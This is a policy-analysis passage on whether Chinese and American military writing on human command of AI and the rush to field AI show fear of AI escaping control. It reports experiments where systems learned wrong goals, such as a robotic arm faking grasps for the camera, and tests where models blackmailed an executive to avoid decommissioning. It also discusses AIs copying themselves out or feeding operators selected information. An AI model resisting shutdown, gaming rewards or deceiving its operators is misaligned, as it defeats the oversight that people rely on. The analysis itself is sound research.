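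Another reason comes from the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Mao Zedong taught this to a poorly equipped army that faced better-armed enemies. A *PLA Daily* article on people's war (2023) repeats it almost unchanged, saying that the main factor in victory is "people, not things" (是人而不是物). Zhang (2024) applied the idea to AI in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Chinese navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*. Zhang wrote that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, and that soldiers and the common people still determine how a war ends.

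This teaching doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In the same article, Zhang expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". The impatient 2021 author also thought that AI's ability to perceive, decide and strike would represent an "ultimate showdown" of human intelligence. On that view, people would still decide a war fought between two robot armies, because people wrote the software.

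Jia Yushu, a scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacked this vagueness in *现代化战争中的人和装备* (2020). Jia thought that "people are the decisive factor" might be unobjectionable as abstract philosophy but was laughable when applied to particular people and equipment, and that anyone who uses the phrase should first explain which people it refers to. Jia complained that most Chinese writers treat such principles as sacred dogma. If that is right, an author may add the phrase to an article on AI out of habit.

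Writers can also quote Marxist authorities in support of technology. In October 2026, an article on military AI in *PLA Daily* opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances change the way armies fight, often against the commander's will. Engels meant that generals have to adapt to new weapons whether they like it or not. A search for articles about machines acting "against the commander's will" could easily return this one by mistake.

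The last reason is the Party's control of the army. An article on Party organizations in *PLA Daily* (2021) called for the Party's "absolute leadership" to reach every unit and every soldier directly. The article was about indoctrination and discipline, not AI, but its reasoning applies fairly easily to machines, because the Party can educate, promote or imprison an officer but not an algorithm. *Science of Military Strategy*, in Mayer's reading, extends the Party's leadership to how the armed forces adopt AI.

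But the Party's desire for control isn't always a reason to keep humans in command. Bresnick and two colleagues suggested that China's leaders may want AI because they distrust their officers, and a leader who fears disloyal generals might prefer software that has no patron and can't join a faction.

None of these five reasons for keeping a human in command requires a belief that AI might resist its operators. Responsibility, officers' standing and Maoist teaching would still be reasons even if engineers could guarantee that an AI would always obey orders. Judgment would be too, unless the AI also made better decisions than commanders did. Whether Party control was still a reason would depend on whose orders the AI obeyed.

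### Lim's count

Lim measured how often *PLA Daily* affirms human command. The corpus contains more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, and Lim's counts come from the roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
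| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim searched the full text of the articles for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". No one sorted the articles by hand or with an automated classifier.

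This method is consistent and repeatable, but it can't distinguish between an author who demands a human in the loop and one who describes American policy on the subject. It also misses authors who make the same point in unusual words. It counts demands for human authority but not the reasons for them, so all 153 articles could contain appeals to responsibility, or they could contain a mixture of all five grounds.

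Articles on AI and affirmations of the commander's authority grew by similar factors. If the affirmations had only kept pace with the articles, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025. So about two thirds of their increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI, and only about a third from affirming human authority in a larger share of those articles. Even that third is uncertain, because the shares for the two years would have been equal if the search had found 14 more affirmations in 2018. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the affirmations barely increased relative to those.

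The counts support Lim's conclusion that enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the insistence on human command, but they are poor evidence of growing alarm. If PLA authors had become much more afraid of their AI systems over these seven years, which include the release of ChatGPT, we might expect the share to have risen more steeply. However, a fixed official line could have kept the share steady whatever the authors felt.

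### Why the newspaper rarely mentions the Party

Lim found that when *PLA Daily* defends human command, operational framings (the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command) outnumber framings about Party leadership or political control by well over 20 to one.

Lim warns against concluding that the PLA's reasons are professional and not political, because professional duty and Party control aren't separate in the PLA. An argument in operational language can serve a political purpose, and the ratio measures only the language authors use, not their motives.

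There are also more ordinary reasons for a lopsided ratio. An article about command will contain the word "commander" whatever its author's aim. The newspaper also runs different kinds of article on different pages. The 2021 article on absolute leadership appeared on an ideology page, while military theorists usually write for the Military Forum page. And nobody in the PLA may openly dispute the Party's leadership, so an author who wants to persuade colleagues has little reason to argue for that leadership. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar reason why engineering journals don't discuss politically reliable AI.

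The ratio is decent evidence that PLA authors consider responsibility and military judgment respectable arguments, but it barely supports the conclusion that Party control matters to them only a twentieth as much.

### Command at headquarters, freedom at the front

"Human command" may also cover less than it seems. In the 52 Chinese articles CNA reviewed for its 2021 study, most authors wanted firm human command only at the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to fight and for what. A minority expected weapons to become fully autonomous. Those who wanted people in command gave reasons that included accountability, human creativity and the Marxist teaching that people are decisive.

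NIDS (2022), a study from a Japanese defense ministry institute, describes the same division of labor. PLA writers expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting while people set strategy and commanded campaigns from the rear. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither was written with an AI in mind that could also help set strategy.

The New Year's Eve article of 2024 can support both tight and loose control. Its author prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", but also wants machines to suggest actions and commanders to make the final decision. A drone that hunts for tanks on a commander's instructions is executing a human plan even if no one approves its attacks, but if commanders must make the final decision, the drone has to propose each attack and wait. According to The Star, the author also thought that even autonomous missile defenses typically leave the final decision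 to their operators, but in automatic mode the Patriot batteries of 2003 fired unless someone stopped them.

The five reasons explain this division fairly well. A general can take responsibility for a campaign without seeing every shot, and Party control matters most where the largest decisions are made. Fear of escape would explain the division less well, because someone with that fear would care more about how capable a system is and whether people could shut it down than about the rank of the officer who uses it. But the most capable AI may well end up at headquarters, so the division doesn't rule out that fear.

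### American reasons

American officers and officials give several of the same reasons. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* (2019) describes a planned network that would match targets with weapons in seconds. Generals and civilian officials warned that the network had to leave room for human judgment, creativity and ethics. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced a unit to speed up its adoption of AI. Huitt, an Army lieutenant colonel, responded the following July in *Leadership* (2025) with a view similar to that of the New Year's Eve article, writing that AI "cannot replace the critical human factor in leadership decision-making".

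Some Americans, like some Chinese authors, doubt this. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, disputes the common belief that human control matters more as the stakes rise. It argues that people in a crisis have little time and incomplete information, so they catch fewer errors when errors do the most harm.

The United States has no equivalent of Maoist teaching. Its closest parallel to Party control is civilian control of the armed forces, which works through the chain of command that President Trump told AI developers to respect in his June 2026 memorandum. American policy leaves more room for interpretation than the speeches do, because Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't define them.

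The two governments can therefore agree on human control without agreeing on why. When Xi and President Biden met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi could have had the Party's authority in mind and Biden the president's, and both could have worried about a false alarm.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026), a chapter from a Defense Department institute in Honolulu, is the clearest case of a demand for human responsibility without a fear of escape. It begins with Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, testifying about radiation safety in 1961 that people who delegate a responsibility still have it. Filler then calls fears of superintelligent machines turning on their creators speculative, and thinks they distract from more immediate dangers. A call for human responsibility is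 therefore not always a sign of such fears.

### How much a demand for human control reveals

Some PLA authors do base their case for human command on danger, but often on a danger other than escape. In May 2020, an author in *PLA Daily* warned that human supervision of military AI might weaken greatly or even disappear. The article describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power fields unreliable AI because it is afraid of falling behind the others. Automated systems then leave an opponent so little time to respond that both sides are tempted to strike first. In this account, people lose control because their own governments give it up, even if the AI never resists anyone.

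A military's demand for human control is weak evidence that its leaders fear escape, because they have so many other reasons to make it. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the five grounds, by itself, has a 50% chance of leading a military to publish such a demand, and that they work independently. The chance that none of them does is 1 in 32, so the demand would appear about 97% of the time even if the leaders had no fear of escape. If fear of escape is a sixth ground of the same strength, the demand would appear about 98% of the time. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the leaders feared escape should therefore raise that estimate to 20.3% after seeing the demand.

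The five grounds aren't really independent, because an officer who cares about responsibility probably cares about judgment too. In the extreme case, they would amount to a single ground with a 50% chance of producing the demand for human command, and fear of escape would raise that chance to 75%. The demand would then raise a reader's estimate that the fear is present from 20% to about 27%. The true effect probably lies between these figures. The 153 articles from 2025 don't multiply it, because most of them repeat an approved line.

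Human command is also a weak safeguard against escape. An AI that could deceive its operators might leave a general in place to sign every order, but the general would be relying on information the AI had selected. An author who feared this would probably ask for more than a commander's signature, such as a way to check the AI's account of the battlefield independently. A call for human command would be stronger evidence that its author fears escape if the author gave a reason that applies only to a machine that resists correction, for example that commanders who hand over their authority may be unable to take it back.

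## Arguments from military caution to belief in escape, and the arguments against

Military authors rarely give a reason of that kind. A reader could still try to show that defense establishments believe in escape by combining the warnings they do publish with a general claim about capable machines. This argument from caution runs as follows:

1. Military authors write that autonomous systems may act against the intentions of the people who use them.
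2. People can't reliably stop a capable enough system that acts against their intentions.
3. The institutions that publish the warnings accept both claims.
4. So those institutions believe that AI could escape human control.

The opposing argument is that a military that believed AI could escape would not rush to field autonomous systems. The American and Chinese militaries are both rushing to field them, so by this argument neither believes that AI could escape.

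### Acting against intentions

Military authors in both countries do warn that machines may act against people's intentions, but these warnings cover very different events. In 1991, a software error in a Patriot battery's timing system kept it from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites the case as an example of unreliability. The battery failed to act, so there was no action for anyone to stop.

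The claim that people can't stop a capable system is plausible only if the system keeps pursuing an objective its operators didn't intend. Most military warnings are about poor sensors, jamming and mistaken targets. An author can fear jamming without believing anything about machines with the wrong objectives, so the argument from these warnings to belief in escape uses "against intentions" in two different senses.

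CNAS suggests telling the two problems apart by asking what would happen if the system became more capable. A drone that confuses trucks with tanks because its software is poor will make fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, but one that has learned to attack the wrong things will find and hit more of them.

### Whether people could stop the system

Military texts seldom claim that people couldn't stop a capable AI. Jim Mitre of RAND told senators that an AGI might resist being turned off, but he was speaking for himself, and Rong and Hu only ask whether people could control one. American policy assumes that people can stop an AI, since Directive 3000.09 requires the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, finds the same assumption in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum. In *What Trump’s National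 Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint assessment with Michael Horowitz, Nguyen writes that the memorandum's standard requires an AI system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong".

Requiring an off switch shows only that officials worry careless designers might leave one out. If they thought no off switch would work on a capable system, they would have reason to forbid the system, and the directive doesn't forbid any systems.

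The claim is also too sweeping. According to CNAS, whether a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there depends on its hacking skills, its access to the internet and the defenses around it. A brilliant planning system on an isolated computer might be easy to switch off. An officer could therefore expect machines to surpass people and still believe that good security will contain them. Even if the officer is wrong about the security, the mistake would not show a hidden belief in escape.

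To believe in escape, a defense establishment must accept both that weapons may act against human intentions and that people would be unable to stop them. The Pentagon plainly accepts the first claim, because it regulates the danger. The PLA has at least let its newspaper print the same warning. Neither has publicly committed itself to the second claim.

### Wrong goals as a shared cause

A defender of the argument from caution can reply that unreliability and escape are related dangers, because both can begin when a system learns a goal slightly different from the one its trainers wanted.

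CNAS describes two experiments in which this happened. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. In the other, researchers trained a program to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still went right. The researchers had rewarded the correct result, but the training didn't distinguish getting the coin from going right.

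Neither system could resist anyone, but a much more capable system that had learned a wrong goal might treat an attempt to correct it as an obstacle. CNAS calls such a system "misaligned" and writes that it is more likely than an unreliable one to "actively counteract attempts at correction". In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, leading models had access to email at an imaginary company. When they learned that an executive was having an affair, they regularly blackmailed the executive to avoid being decommissioned. The scenario was contrived, and CNAS notes that models in actual use have behaved less badly than models in experiments. But the tests show that a model needs only ordinary skills, such as writing an email, to work against its own removal.

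One argument is that drones learning the wrong lesson and AI escape differ only in degree, so a military that worries about the first is already worrying about an early stage of the second.

The reply is largely right about machines, but the argument is about what institutions believe, and people often fail to combine things they know. A homeowner may know that the roof leaks and that leaks rot beams, yet never expect the roof to fall in. We could call that careless, but we couldn't infer that the homeowner secretly expects a collapse.

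The reply also covers only warnings about what a system learns. A jammed radio doesn't give a drone a goal of its own, however capable the drone is. The directive's requirement to analyze emergent behavior could count as a warning of this kind. *PLA Daily*'s June 2026 article on AI models that flatter commanders fits best, because it attributed the flattery to how people train the models. But the danger it described was that commanders would be misled, rather than that a model would resist correction.

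The recommendations in *Off Target* seem to imply that the government hasn't made this connection either. The paper urges national security agencies to treat alignment as distinct from reliability, hire people who understand it, and run exercises that test whether existing safeguards would contain a model working against its operators. Some agencies may already do this in secret, but think tanks don't usually devote a paper to recommending what they believe officials are already doing.

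### The American rush

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". Troops were to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. One of seven leading projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps of an attack.

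Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that aren't in law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying in a speech, "We are blowing up these barriers." The senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive it, though the unclassified memorandum doesn't mention the directive. The Senate's draft defense bill would make the review a legal requirement, which the board couldn't waive.

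On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to get autonomous and robotic equipment adopted quickly across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Hegseth gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to prepare the command. The team's leaders wrote in an October letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they planned to measure success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that the military can produce at scale (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

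They set these deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

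A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress doesn't provide it, the memo's authors wrote, the secretary can delegate powers that already exist.

### The Chinese rush

The best evidence of Chinese haste comes from the PLA's requests for bids from companies. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

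The same three researchers drew on this work for *China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*. It describes drone swarms China is developing that could identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. The researchers found the breadth and speed of the PLA's experiments "striking".

In a commentary on 23 April 2026, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, citing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the newspaper called rapid change "inevitable" and saw the campaign as the first to use AI through the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence to assessing the results. That August, China unveiled an AI system that helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets in mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air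 strikes* (2026).

The April commentary recommended homing weapons that work despite electronic interference, and swarms that move into formation and attack autonomously, but it also cautioned that this should be done while "adhering to the principle of 'human-in-the-loop'", in Liu's translation. These aims are hard to combine, since a person might approve such a weapon's target before launch but be unable to call it off.

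Chinese technical studies have also examined how local command posts could keep working after they lose contact with headquarters, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). If software ran those posts, the PLA would be trying to build AI that keeps operating without its commanders, which an army that feared escape would be unlikely to want. But officers may run the posts instead, and the aim is for command to survive enemy attacks.

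### Haste is not yet fielding

Much of this evidence shows what the two militaries want, not what they have. The American command doesn't exist yet, and its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities", many of which may have a human operator. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and couldn't tell whether the PLA adopted anything developed in response to the requests they did find. They suspect that the PLA has low expectations for each project. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual ones, so other researchers can't easily check them. The call for speed in *PLA Daily* also suggests that the PLA wasn't yet moving as fast as the newspaper wanted.

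This objection does not defeat the argument from haste, because leaders who feared escape would presumably be reluctant even to order haste. A bigger problem is the argument's assumption that fear would make a government wait.

### Why a fearful government might hurry

Suppose an AI that escaped would cost each of two rivals 100 units, whichever of them had built it. Falling behind the other militarily costs 5, and pulling ahead gains 5. The chance of escape is 10% if both rush, 8% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A government can then expect these losses:

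| | The rival rushes | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The government rushes | 10 | 3 |
| The government waits | 13 | 1 |

If its leaders expect the rival to rush, they lose less by rushing too, even though they put the chance of disaster at one in ten. Waiting is the better choice only if they trust the rival to wait as well. The figures are invented, but they show that the decision can depend less on the total danger than on how much a country adds to it by rushing, which here is two percentage points.

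Hegseth reasoned similarly when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He concedes that imperfect alignment is a risk but ranks it below the risk of delay. Someone who feared escape could write the same sentence if they feared a Chinese lead more.

It's unclear whether Hegseth had escape in mind, because the memorandum doesn't define "alignment". CNAS found that the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines it broadly, as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. By that definition, a chatbot with a political slant could also be misaligned, and Hegseth complains about ideological "tuning" in the same memorandum.

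Officials may also believe they can hurry and still be careful. Nguyen reads the June memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". If rivalry and such confidence would lead 80% of governments that fear escape to hurry, compared with 95% of the others, then a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that a government fears escape should lower that estimate only to about 17% after seeing it hurry.

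Leaders could also fear future AI without fearing the drones they buy now. CNAS considers the risk most acute for models that are skilled at cyber operations and for models that help develop other AI, which might pass their flaws on to their successors. A cheap attack drone is neither kind of model, so a leader with these fears could order thousands of drones for the new command without contradiction.

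This objection is weaker for the January memorandum. The models Hegseth wanted within 30 days are general-purpose and keep getting more capable. Since the public can already use them, the military adds to the danger mainly by giving them access to its networks, data and weapons. But an official who was afraid of future models would probably want the wait to get longer as models improved, and the unclassified text doesn't provide for that.

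Finally, different people may write the warnings and buy the weapons. This is plausible in China, where Lim finds that the PLA's purchases and its newspaper "diverge" over whether AI might replace commanders. It can't be the whole explanation, since the April commentary called for both speed and human control. In the United States, Hegseth is responsible for both the directive and the rush, though different officials do the daily work. Where the offices disagree, the argument from caution is weakened too, because both arguments treat a large institution as though it held a single set of beliefs.

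### What remains in the American case

Military caution is evidence that American officials expect AI systems to depart from their orders at times and want to be able to correct them. The president issued the White House memorandum's requirement for "robust, steerable, controllable" systems, so the worry isn't limited to a few engineers. But this caution doesn't show that officials expect correction to fail.

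The argument from haste supports the conclusion that, in January 2026, the head of the department didn't think escape by the models then available, or by those due soon, was likely enough to justify a delay. His order is better evidence for this than any number of drone purchases, because he explicitly weighed delay against imperfect alignment. We can infer little from the order about what he expects from much more capable AI, and even less about what his subordinates expect.

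### What remains in the Chinese case

Both arguments are weaker for China. The argument from caution shows that *PLA Daily* lets its authors warn about machines that act against human intentions and training that rewards the wrong behavior. It also let Rong and Hu ask whether people could control an AGI. No known Chinese order commits the PLA to an answer.

For China, the argument from haste lacks a public counterpart to Hegseth's memorandum, in which a leader compares the risks of AI with the risks of delay. Chinese leaders may also have an extra motive for hurrying, because leaders who distrust their officers might accept considerable risk from software. The PLA's haste is therefore even weaker evidence about fear of escape than the Pentagon's.

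Still, no such fear has kept the PLA from experimenting widely with the AI it can get now, or its newspaper from publishing demands for more. The procurement requests date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how Chinese leaders judge the far more capable models that have appeared since.
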